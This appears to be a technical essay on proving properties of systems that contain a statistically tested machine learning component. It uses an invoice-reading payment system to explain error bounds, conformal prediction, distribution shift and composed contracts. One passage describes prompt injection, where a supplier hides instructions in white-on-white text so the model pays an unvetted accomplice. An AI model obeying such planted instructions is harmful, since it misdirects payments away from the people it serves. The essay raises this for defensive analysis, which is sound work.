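# Formal guarantees for systems that contain a statistically tested machine learning component

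## Why a tested model does not fit into an ordinary proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precise specification. Engineers apply it to chips, operating-system kernels and security protocols, where a rare fault can do great damage. A proof covers every run that its premises allow, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. Many systems now contain a machine learning model, and the model's makers can usually offer a score on a test set but no proof. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prove something about the whole system, because the proof needs a premise about every part, and a test score describes the model's performance only on the inputs tested.

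### What a proof takes from its parts

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that a verification tool needs: a description of the system, a description of its environment, and the property to prove. Engineers rarely verify a large system all at once. They give each part a contract, then prove the property of the whole system from the contracts, without using the code behind them.

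In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved a fast Java sorter correct. Under its eight-line contract, if the caller passes an array of at most 2³¹ − 256 integers, the routine finishes without an error, the array holds the same values as before, no value is greater than the one after it, and no other existing memory has changed. The proof took about a million steps for some 900 lines of code, but a programmer proving something about a program that calls the sorter needs only the contract. Because the contract holds for every permitted array, it holds for whichever one the calling program produces.

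The history of TimSort illustrates the value of a proof that covers all inputs. TimSort is the default sorter in Python, Java and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that it runs on billions of devices. It had been in use for about a decade, with almost no hint of a bug, when their group tried to prove it correct and found that it was not. They then wrote a generator that builds arrays with many short sorted stretches, and TimSort crashes on such arrays.

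Every proof rests on assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and *What the Proofs Assume* lists that proof's assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) are correct, that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts, and that the boot code leaves the kernel in a consistent state. Cryptographers rely on riskier assumptions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, required that an attacker be unable to forge a signature on any new message, even after obtaining signatures on messages of their choice and choosing each one based on the earlier signatures. Nobody can prove this outright for a practical scheme. Instead, the proofs show that a successful forger could also solve some problem that researchers believe to be hard. For ML-DSA, a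 current standard, IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) names a lattice problem called Module Learning with Errors.

A cryptographic hardness assumption may turn out false, but a proof can still be built on it. In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) give two properties of such assumptions. They are concrete, meaning that they concern a particular object, and one can judge them without knowing how they will be used. A lattice problem is equally hard whether the signature based on it protects a bank transfer or a chat message. The accuracy of a trained model is concrete enough, but one cannot judge it without knowing how the model will be used, because it changes with the inputs people give the model.

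### A model that reads invoices

The example from here on is an accounts-payable system. Suppliers send invoices as files. A language model reads each invoice and returns a payee and an amount. Ordinary code then pays the amount if it does not exceed a fixed limit, say €10,000. The code is short, and a proof about it would be routine.

The model is a *learned component*: a part of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from training and which people know only through tests. Call it M, the invoice x and the output y. To say that M makes mistakes, one needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. That is the *specification predicate* φ(x, y), a yes-or-no condition on an input and an output that says whether the output is acceptable. Here φ(x, y) = 1 if the payee and amount in y are the ones that invoice x states, and 0 otherwise. One also needs an *input distribution* D, the probability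 distribution from which the component's inputs are assumed to come; for the firm this might be the stream of invoices that its suppliers send in a normal year. The *error rate* is then

ε = Pr[φ(x, y) = 0], with x ~ D and y ~ M(x).

The probability is taken over both the choice of invoice and the model's randomness, since a language model may produce different outputs for the same invoice. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) identifies these two features, the model's probabilistic behaviour and the role of data, as the differences between verifying trained models and ordinary verification.

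Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, got a best F1 score of 97.61% from Gemini 1.5 Pro on synthetic Spanish electricity bills. (F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of values present that the model found.) Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a newer one may well do better. The score also counts single fields, while φ requires payee and amount to be right together, so 2.39% is not the ε of the payment system. They also report an earlier result for a classical machine learning method on the same collection of bills. Its precision was 91.86% on page layouts that were in its training data and 67.20% on layouts that were not. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the distribution of bills, and a firm that takes on a new group of suppliers changes D even if the model stays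 the same.

We can supply the missing premise by assuming that M reads every invoice correctly. This treats M as a *trusted oracle*, a component that a proof assumes to answer every query correctly. The resulting proof is valid, but if M can misread even one invoice, the premise is false and the theorem gives no guarantee about any run.

Assuming that a tested model is perfect is harder to justify than the similar idealisation that cryptographers make in the random-oracle model. Proofs in that model treat a concrete hash function (a fixed procedure that scrambles data into a short string) as if it were a perfectly random function, which it is not. Judson and Feigenbaum note that this allows security "proofs" for some insecure constructions, and that cryptographers use the model widely all the same. But those constructions are pathological, whereas an invoice reader fails in ordinary use,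 at a rate that the firm has itself measured. Cryptographers also imagine an ideal functionality, a perfectly honest party that does the whole task, but they use it as a standard for judging the real system and don't assume that they actually have such a party.

### Average inputs, all inputs, chosen inputs

"The model reads invoices correctly" can mean at least three things, and most of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

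The *average-case* claim is the one that tests support:

Pr[φ(x, y) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε, with x ~ D and y ~ M(x).

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's correctness this way, then shows how little assurance this gives someone with a particular question. In its example, Bob asks a language model an algebra problem and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the score alone does not establish that 42 is correct, because it describes a population of problems and his may be one of the hard ones.

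The *every-input* claim moves the invoice out of the probability and puts "for all" in front:

for every x: Pr[φ(x, y) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ, with y ~ M(x).

Only the model's randomness remains inside. The sorter satisfies a claim of this form with δ = 0.

The *chosen-input* claim puts "for all" in front of the attacker instead:

for every efficient attacker A: Pr[φ(x, y) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ, with x chosen by A and y ~ M(x).

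A full statement must also specify what A may do before choosing, such as querying the model or inspecting its weights. The signature definition has this form.

The every-input claim implies the other two. The average-case claim implies neither of them, whatever the value of ε, because an attacker can send inputs on which the model always fails, however rare they are under D. The chosen-input claim implies the average-case claim whenever some efficient program can produce samples from D, because that program counts as an attacker.

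For signatures, the chosen-input claim is weaker than the every-input claim. A valid forgery always exists as a string of bits, but the key is random, and no efficient attacker can find the string. For one fixed, already trained model, the chosen-input claim is no weaker. If there is a bad invoice, there is also a very short program that prints it, and that program counts as an efficient attacker even if nobody knows how to write it. To keep the two claims distinct, a definition must either restrict the attackers or let chance choose the model after the attacker is fixed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) does the second by including the training in the definition. A benchmark average cannot establish even the paper's notion of good behaviour without an attacker, because that notion requires an acceptable result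 with probability at least p for *every* efficient way of producing prompts, including the program that always prints one particular invoice.

There are mixtures as well. Research on adversarial robustness trains a model to minimise

E over (x, label) ~ D of [ max over small changes d of loss(x + d) ],

which takes the worst case over small alterations of an input and the average over the inputs themselves. That is some protection against a doctored photograph of a stop sign. A supplier who composes an invoice from scratch has no reason to stay close to anything in D. When someone offers a guarantee about a model, then, it pays to ask where the "for all" stands. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) puts this question to earlier work on verifying model outputs: does the guarantee bound the acceptance of wrong answers for every strategy of the party that gives them, or only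 an average error over tasks?

### Two goals for the payment system

The firm has a correctness goal: the payment matches the invoice. Suppose a proof about the code shows that, whatever payee and amount the model returns, the code pays exactly that amount to exactly that payee or pays nothing. A wrong payment then requires a wrong reading. So for invoices from D,

Pr[wrong payment] ≤ Pr[φ(x, y) = 0] = ε.

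With ε at 1% and 10,000 invoices a month, the firm should expect at most 100 wrong payments a month, none of them above €10,000. Whether that is acceptable is a business decision. Clerks also misread invoices, and most suppliers will return an overpayment. The argument now relies on a measured error rate instead of a trusted oracle.

The firm also has a security goal, which is that no supplier can cause a payment to a third party, such as an accomplice whom the firm has never vetted. Here the supplier writes x, so D has no bearing on it. Suppose one invoice in a million in the normal stream has a feature that makes the model return the wrong payee. This adds only a millionth to ε, too little for a test set of ordinary size to reveal, but a supplier who discovers the feature can put it on every invoice. The feature need not be obscure. Language models sometimes treat text in a document as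 an instruction, and an attack that exploits this is known as prompt injection. Villa and colleagues use the example of a model that summarises unread emails and must not treat their contents as instructions. An invoice can carry such instructions in white type on a white background.

The security goal therefore needs a statement that holds for inputs an attacker chooses, and a low ε does not provide one. More accurate reading may not help either, because a supplier can print the accomplice's account number in the box for bank details. If the model copies that number faithfully, it satisfies φ and the code pays the accomplice, so the security goal fails without any error. Even a trusted oracle for reading invoices would achieve only the correctness goal.

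Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system without giving the learned component an exact specification of its own. In their example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from any object, a property that does not mention machine learning. The security goal is similar. It concerns who sent the invoice and who got the money, and ordinary code can compare the two if the firm knows reliably who sent the invoice. The correctness goal depends on what the invoice says, so ordinary code cannot check it without the model.

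### A specification that nobody can run

If ordinary code could quickly compute φ(x, y), the firm's predicate for separating good readings from bad ones, the system could test each output before paying and refuse the bad ones. No misreading would then lead to a payment, however poor the model. The system could probably do without the model, because 500 suppliers on file and 40 numbers on the page give only 20,000 possible pairs of payee and amount, and a program could try them all. Where there are too many possible answers to try, a computable φ would still provide a check but would not replace the model. Following earlier work on whether filters for harmful output can exist, Villa and colleagues point out that a computable test for harm would already be such a filter. They state flatly that their predicate cannot be implemented.

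φ is rarely uncomputable in the mathematical sense, but a program that evaluates it is hard to write. A clerk can usually evaluate φ on a given invoice in half a minute. A program that decides whether €1,240 is the amount due must find that amount on a page with an unfamiliar layout and distinguish it from the subtotal, last month's balance and the first of three instalments, which is the task the firm bought the model to do. *VERIFAI* (2019) says that a formal specification is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write for perception tasks in general, including conversation in natural language. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit specification for the vehicles' perception modules, but acknowledges that it is not mathematically precise.

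ε is still meaningful, because a probability requires only that φ have a definite value on each pair, not that a program can compute it. In practice, people supply these values one invoice at a time, and the resulting labelled test set can be used to bound ε with a stated confidence. The labels can be expensive. *Refereed Learning* (2025) mentions models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, where finding each true value may require a physical experiment. It also warns that cryptographers' efficient methods for checking that an untrusted party carried out a computation as promised are ill-suited to assessing accuracy. A proof that a vendor ran the agreed model on the invoice does not show that the model read the invoice correctly.

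Parts of φ are often computable, and checking them is useful. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) tested an extractor that got 94% of fields right, and also checked whether the extracted net amount, tax and rounding added up to the gross amount. The extractor passed 93% of consistency checks of this general kind. A failed check is a good reason to hold a payment, but a passed check is only weak evidence that the extractor read the invoice correctly. It is no evidence about the payee, who is not part of the sum, and a dishonest supplier can also submit an invoice whose amounts add up.

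The firm can know its code completely, but it knows whether φ holds only for a sample of invoices, and it knows ε only up to some confidence and only while invoices keep coming from D. This is enough to bound wrong payments in ordinary business, but it gives no guarantee against a supplier who chooses the invoice. Other claims about the model would support other conclusions, and some conclusions may need no claim about the model. The question is which statements about the system follow from which statements about the model.

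## What test results establish about a component

The firm has a labelled test set and a model whose true error rate ε is unknown. The test can establish at most a *statistical contract*, which states that ε is below a given bound, at a given confidence, for inputs from a given distribution. A proof about the payment system can use this contract as a premise, but the theorem has to include all three parts, because the test doesn't establish the bound with certainty and an error rate is only defined for a particular distribution.

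### A test without errors

Suppose the firm settles on a model, draws n invoices independently from D and has a clerk compare each reading with the page. The clerk finds no error. If the error rate is ε, such a clean result has probability (1 − ε)^n, which is small when ε is large. The firm can therefore rule out every ε that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot rule out solves

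(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small.

If the model makes no errors on 3,000 test invoices, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. The firm handles 500 invoices a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, the model would misread one invoice every two days on average, and the chance that it misreads at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%.

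The 95% describes the test procedure, not the model. If the firm repeated the test many times with fresh invoices, its bound would fall below the true ε in at most 5% of cases. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound requires about 4,600 invoices, all processed correctly. The derivation also assumes that the firm stops changing the model before it draws the invoices. If somebody rewrites the prompt until all 3,000 come out right, the formula no longer applies and the firm needs new invoices.

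Independent test cases are hard to get. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, and a model that misreads one will often misread the next. In the extreme case, the model reads each supplier's invoices either all correctly or all wrongly. If the firm then draws 30 suppliers at random and tests 100 invoices from each, it has 3,000 invoices but only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Real invoices fall somewhere between this case and full independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that, for software in general, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures leads in the worst case to badly overconfident claims.

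### A test with errors

When the clerk does find errors, similar reasoning gives the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x errors in n invoices and confidence 1 − α, its two ends solve

Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) · ε_low^k · (1 − ε_low)^(n−k) = α/2,

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · ε_high^k · (1 − ε_high)^(n−k) = α/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k invoices out of n. At the upper end, a result with x errors or fewer would have had a probability of only α/2. With three errors in 3,000 invoices, the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, and with thirty errors from 0.68% to 1.42%. A contract needs only the upper end, so the firm can spend the whole 5% there, which lowers 0.29% to 0.26%. The bound for a clean test in the previous section did the same.

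Many published evaluations instead use a normal approximation, which fails when a model makes few errors. The interval's width depends on the observed error rate, so after a test without errors it shrinks to a single point at zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test cases. They recommend Wilson's interval, which is a better approximation, or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval is wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) covers evaluations with 15 to 100 cases. In that paper, Wilson's interval contained the true value 95.3% of the time on average, against 82.5% for the popular bootstrap method, but only 90.8% of the time in the worst scenario. The exact interval still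 seems the better choice for a premise in a proof, since its coverage never drops below the stated level.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, based on many sampled answers. For the firm, this would mean having the model read one invoice thousands of times. The resulting bound would cover the effect of the model's randomness on that invoice, but would not apply to any other invoice. The paper's main contribution is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. A program searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The true probability of harm is at least this sum. No comparable shortcut exists for the upper bound, because the program would have to show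 that the rest of the tree is harmless.

### Conformal prediction

The binomial bound is one number for the whole stream of invoices, but the firm would also like to know which readings to doubt. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

1. Choose a score V(x, y) that is large when the answer y looks wrong to the model on invoice x, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
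2. Take N invoices that played no part in training the model, and compute the score of the correct answer on each. These are the calibration scores.
3. Choose the share α of misses to allow, sort the scores, and let the quantile q be the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest.
4. For a new invoice x, return every y with V(x, y) ≤ q. This is the prediction set C(x).

With N = 999 and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest score. The correct answer on the new invoice also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the 1,000 invoices are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ties aside). The correct answer falls inside the set whenever its rank is 950 or lower, so

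Pr[correct answer ∈ C(x)] ≥ 1 − α.

The argument holds for a model of any quality, but a poor model produces large sets. If α is too small for N, the rank in step 3 exceeds N, so the procedure sets q to infinity and returns every possible answer. Avoiding this at a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration invoices.

The probability in this guarantee averages over both the new invoice and the draw of the calibration invoices. A firm calibrates only once, and with N = 999 the coverage it gets varies from one calibration to another with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Coverage can vary more between types of invoice. If the set always contains the right answer for the 90% of invoices with familiar layouts, but only half the time for the 10% with unfamiliar layouts, such as those from a new supplier, overall coverage is still exactly 95%.

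Without further assumptions, no procedure can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for each individual invoice. The calibration data will almost never contain a copy of the new invoice, so they would look the same if its correct answer were different. A procedure that meets the guarantee in every such case must include each possible answer with probability 95%, so its sets contain nearly every answer. Calibrating each group of invoices separately gives coverage per group, as long as each group has enough invoices. The threshold can also vary with the input. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares a standard method with an adaptive one, each calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both reached the target on average, but only the adaptive method came close to it within each category.

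Language models have so many possible answers that prediction sets can become impractically large. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets for the next token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. A standard method produced sets of 847 tokens on average. A version that restricts the vocabulary averaged 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage against a target of 90%. Sets of tokens are of little use to the firm because an amount consists of several tokens, but a similar method could return sets of amounts.

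Suppose a component reads invoices and returns a set of possible answers that includes the correct one for 95% of invoices, and the firm's code pays whenever the set contains a single answer. More than 5% of these payments could be wrong. If 80% of invoices yield a single answer, and all the sets that omit the correct answer are among them, the error rate among paid invoices is 5/80, or 6.25%. The firm therefore needs to bound the error rate among the readings it acts on.

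*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that extracts fields from documents. It scores each field on how legible the print is, whether the value appears where that field usually does, and whether it passes checks such as agreement with a second model. The system approves fields that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. A procedure called Learn-Then-Test uses labelled data to pick the threshold so that, at a chosen confidence level, the error rate among approved fields stays below a target. With a target of 10%, the system approved 49% of fields in a collection of real invoices, 72% in synthetic invoices and 71% in advertising orders. With a target of 5%, it approved 28%, 68% and 41%. When it used the models' own stated confidence as the score instead, it approved at most 7% of fields at the 10%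 target.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. In Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a short calculation gives the limit. Let μ be the error rate over all fields, α the target and p the share of fields that the system approves. At most αp of all fields are approved and wrong, and at most 1 − p are held back and wrong, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

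p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α).

On the real invoices, one of Jin and colleagues' two models got 51.7% of fields right under their matching rules. With a 10% error target for approved fields, even a perfect confidence score would have let the system approve at most 57% of fields. Using this model alone, it approved 39%. On the synthetic invoices the ceiling was 67% and the system approved 66%, so approving many more would require a more accurate model.

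A 10% target is far too lax for paying suppliers, and the choice of bound starts to matter at stricter targets. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, one of the bounds that Kotte compares, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where 1 − δ is the confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence requires 1.5 million approved cases without an error under Hoeffding's inequality, but only 3,000 under the exact binomial bound.

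### Failures too rare to test for

By the 3/n rule, establishing a bound of one error in a million requires testing the component on three million invoices without an error. At half a minute per label, a clerk would need 25,000 hours to label them. Few firms need a bound this tight or would pay for it, but some software has to meet much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from a common rule for civil aircraft that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in 10⁹ hours of operation.

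If failures come at a constant rate λ, the software survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 with λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour gives t = 3 × 10⁹ hours, so the software would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure to support the claim that λ ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over λ that expresses what the assessor believes before the test) and updates it on the results. They find that, for an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This assessor would need to see 10⁹ hours without failure, about 114,000 years, before giving the software an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours.

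Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion with a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, and even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure. They identify an exception for a system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested on a new input every tenth of a second. The average wait would then be only 1.3 years. Testing is therefore limited by the number of cases that can be run, not by the hours of operation they represent. An invoice reader is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, because the firm can run it on stored invoices as fast as its computing budget allows. But someone must still check each answer, which Butler and Finelli note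 can take much longer than running the program.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini analyse a command-and-control system whose developers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure more than tripled. Total test time grew faster, from 22 times the current estimate to 70 times, because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This risk is greater for a learned component, since retraining on the misread invoices may change its output on any other invoice, so the count of failure-free cases starts again from zero.

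Bayesians reply that assessors seldom start from ignorance, since they know how a system was built and how similar ones have fared. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but show how strong the prior must be. To end with even odds that a system will run for 10⁶ hours without failure after a test of only 10³ hours, the assessor must have believed before the test that it would run for roughly 10⁶. Few people could honestly write down a full probability distribution over λ. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes it, the assessor states only a few facts about the prior, updates every prior that fits them, and reports the worst result.

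Suppose the only stated fact is a probability θ that the software has no faults at all. The remaining 1 − θ may sit on any failure probability p, and the worst prior puts all of it on one value. After n clean cases, the chance that the next n are also clean is then

[θ + (1 − θ)s²] / [θ + (1 − θ)s], with s = (1 − p)^n.

This is at least 83% when θ = 0.5 and at least 97% when θ = 0.9, for any n, compared with 50% without prior knowledge. So the same test supports a much stronger forecast when combined with a moderate prior belief that the component is perfect. The formula treats the cases as independent, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* extends the approach to correlated ones.

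A belief in perfection may be reasonable for a short program with a proof behind it, but not for a language model that reads invoices. The firm could instead assume a 50% chance that ε is at most 0.01%. After 3,000 clean invoices, the worst-case probability that ε is at most 0.1% is then about 94%. This is a probability about the model itself, unlike the confidence level of a binomial bound. Starting from 10% instead of 50% lowers the result to 62%, so the firm needs good grounds for its initial belief. A record with similar products is one source, but after ten successes out of ten, a standard rule that Littlewood and Strigini cite gives only an 11/12 (92%) probability that the eleventh will succeed. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs, and I doubt that anyone has one for language models either.

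### When the inputs change

A statistical contract holds for invoices from D. Next year's invoices come from some other distribution D′. Let b(x) be the probability that the model misreads invoice x. If the model stays the same, b stays the same too, and only the weights on the invoices change:

ε′ − ε = Σ (D′(x) − D(x)) · b(x).

Since b(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when b is 1 wherever D′ exceeds D and 0 elsewhere. In that case it equals the *total variation distance* TV(D, D′), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Hence

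ε′ ≤ ε + TV(D, D′).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same inequality to bound the loss of coverage in conformal prediction.

The bound is correct, but even a small change in the invoices can make it too loose to be useful. Suppose ε is at most 0.1%, and 5% of next year's invoices come from new suppliers with layouts that D never produced. The distance is 0.05, so the bound on the error rate rises to 5.1%, or from one wrong reading every two days to 25 a day. To keep the bound under 0.2%, the firm could accept only one invoice with a new layout in a thousand. The bound is even looser if the distance is measured on whole pages. Every invoice next year carries a date that no invoice in the test carried, so the two distributions have no page in common, their distance is 1, and the bound doesn't rule out the model failing every time. The firm can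 measure the distance on layouts instead, but only by assuming that the model's error rate on each layout doesn't depend on the date.

A tighter bound needs an assumption about how the distribution changes. If no invoice becomes more than c times as likely as before, so that D′(x) ≤ c · D(x) for every x, then ε′ ≤ cε. With c = 3, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.3%, even though the total variation distance could be as high as 0.67. The assumption suits a firm whose existing suppliers send invoices in new proportions. It fails for a layout that D never produced, and for a supplier who picks invoices to make the model err. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) mentions a conformal method by Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi that protects against every shift within a chosen limit on other measures of divergence.

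If the firm knows the ratio D′(x)/D(x), it can weight each test result by that ratio instead of assuming a worst case. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that conformal coverage still holds with this reweighting, and that a large set of unlabelled new inputs can be enough to estimate the ratio. The method requires that the correct answer for a given input stay the same. This is a mild condition for invoices, since the amount stated on a page doesn't change.

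A simpler version sorts invoices into groups. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% on known layouts and 2% on new ones, and the share of new layouts rises from 5% to 20%. The overall error rate then rises from 0.195% to 0.48%, well below the total variation bound of 15.2%. This calculation requires the firm to test each group separately, and it holds only if the error rate within each group stays the same.

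For gradual drift, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives old data less weight and bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances. If the weights shrink by 1% per invoice, all past invoices together count as at most 99 full-weight invoices. The procedure then returns every possible answer for any α below 1%, so a firm that discounts old data fast enough to follow the drift can no longer certify that errors are rare. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) uses a distance that treats a small change in a score as small, and reduces the coverage gap to 3.2% on six datasets. That gap may be acceptable for a 90% coverage target, but it is 32 times the error rate the firm hoped to certify.

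These methods also fail in practice when the data changes a lot. Kotte calibrated language models to a 10% error target on one dataset and used them on another, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that held back every answer it could not certify met the target in every case, but it needed the correct answer for every input afterwards, including those it had held back. In accounts payable, a clerk reads the held invoices anyway, so the extra work is checking the paid ones. If the clerk checks 30 randomly chosen paid invoices a day, the firm collects 3,000 labels in 100 working days, and its bound applies to the average invoice of the past five months.

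## Combining error rates across a system

The firm's statistical contract covers one model, but a payment may depend on several. Suppose the firm adds a second model, the *matcher*. The first model, the *reader*, still returns the payee's name and the amount on the invoice, and the matcher picks the supplier record for that name. The code then pays the bank account in that record. The firm has tested each model separately and wants a bound on wrong payments.

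### Components in sequence

Engineers specify each component's behavior with an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair of conditions (A, G). If the component's inputs satisfy A, its outputs must satisfy G. For the matcher, A requires the incoming name to be the one stated on the invoice, and G requires the outgoing record to belong to that supplier. A run satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true, so a wrong name from the reader doesn't count against the matcher.

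The probabilistic form adds an error bound ε and a confidence c:

with confidence c: Pr[A ⇒ G] ≥ 1 − ε.

The implication is true whenever A is false, so a contract can look strong because A rarely holds. If one in five files reaching the reader is an invoice, an ε of 0.1% over all files allows an error rate of 0.5% on invoices.

Let R be the event that the reader breaks its contract, and K the event that the matcher breaks its own. If neither happens, the reader returns the right name and amount, the matcher returns the right record, and the proved code pays correctly or not at all. A wrong payment therefore requires R or K, and

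Pr[R or K] = Pr[R] + Pr[K] − Pr[R and K] ≤ ε_R + ε_K.

The *union bound* adds the components' error rates to get an upper limit for the system. If the error rate is 0.1% for the reader and 0.2% for the matcher, at most 0.3% of payments are wrong, or three every two days at 500 invoices a day. The bound holds however the errors are related. Independent errors would give 0.2998%, so for components in sequence the firm would gain almost nothing by assuming independence.

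A test with confidence level c has a chance of at most 1 − c of producing a bound below the true error rate. The bounds from two tests therefore both hold with confidence at least c₁ + c₂ − 1, or at least c₁ · c₂ if the test sets are independent. Two tests at 95% confidence give at least 90% in general and at least 90.25% with independent test sets.

These losses add up in a long chain. Suppose ten tested parts must together have an error rate below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the firm evenly splits both allowances, the 0.1% error rate and the 5% chance that the bound is wrong, it must show that each part's error rate is below 0.01% at 99.5% confidence. That takes about 53,000 error-free cases per part. Testing the whole system takes only 3,000 error-free invoices for the same bound. Separate contracts make sense when some parts come with proofs, which use up neither allowance, or when the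 whole system is too slow or too dangerous to test.

### What arrives from upstream

The union bound relies on the unstated assumption that the names the matcher receives in use come from the same distribution as the names on which the firm measured ε_K.

Suppose a clerk typed the names for the matcher's test in the style of "Müller GmbH", but the reader returns names in the style of "MUELLER GMBH". The reader's contract accepts both spellings. If the matcher handles every name in the clerk's style correctly and fails on every name in capitals, both models have perfect test results, but every payment goes wrong. The matcher breaks its contract on each invoice, and the test could not detect this because it contained no names in capitals.

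The firm can close this gap by allowing only one correct output per invoice, with fixed rules for spelling and capitals. Whenever the reader is right, the matcher then receives what the clerk would have typed, so a test on clerks' transcripts of invoices from D measures the matcher error rate that the firm needs. The firm can also test the matcher on the reader's own outputs, but it must then repeat the test whenever it changes the reader. A proof that covers every possible name avoids the problem. The composition theorem of cryptography similarly relies on a definition that covers every environment.

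The premise is hardest to satisfy when outputs affect later inputs. Suppose the system stores each matched spelling in the supplier's record to help with future matches. One wrong match then puts a spelling in the wrong supplier's record, and later invoices with that spelling go to the wrong supplier too. The firm tested the matcher on clean records, so its ε_K applies to the first day of operation but may not apply after that.

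Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, a controller steers using that estimate, and the new position determines the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divided the taxiway into five bands and counted how often the network identified the correct band on 11,108 test images.

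| True position | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% |
| Left | 2,693 | 36.8% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84.2% |
| Right | 3,304 | 65.8% |
| Far right | 629 | 35.6% |

The overall accuracy is 62.4%, but that number depends on how many test images come from each band. When an aircraft has drifted to the edge, the network receives the images on which it is least accurate. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) also found that the vision system caused more safety violations near the edges of the runway.

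### Replacing the network with a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues deal with the loop by measuring error rates separately for each position. They replace the camera and network with a table of probabilities, then analyse the rest of the system exactly.

1. Divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three ranges, and add error states for leaving the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) and for turning more than 35 degrees.
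2. Build a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true value. For example, of 7,035 images with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly.
3. Divide each row by its total to get probabilities. Here 4,748/7,035 gives 0.675.
4. Write the controller and the aircraft's movement as ordinary transition rules. Together with the probabilities they form a *Markov chain*, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one.
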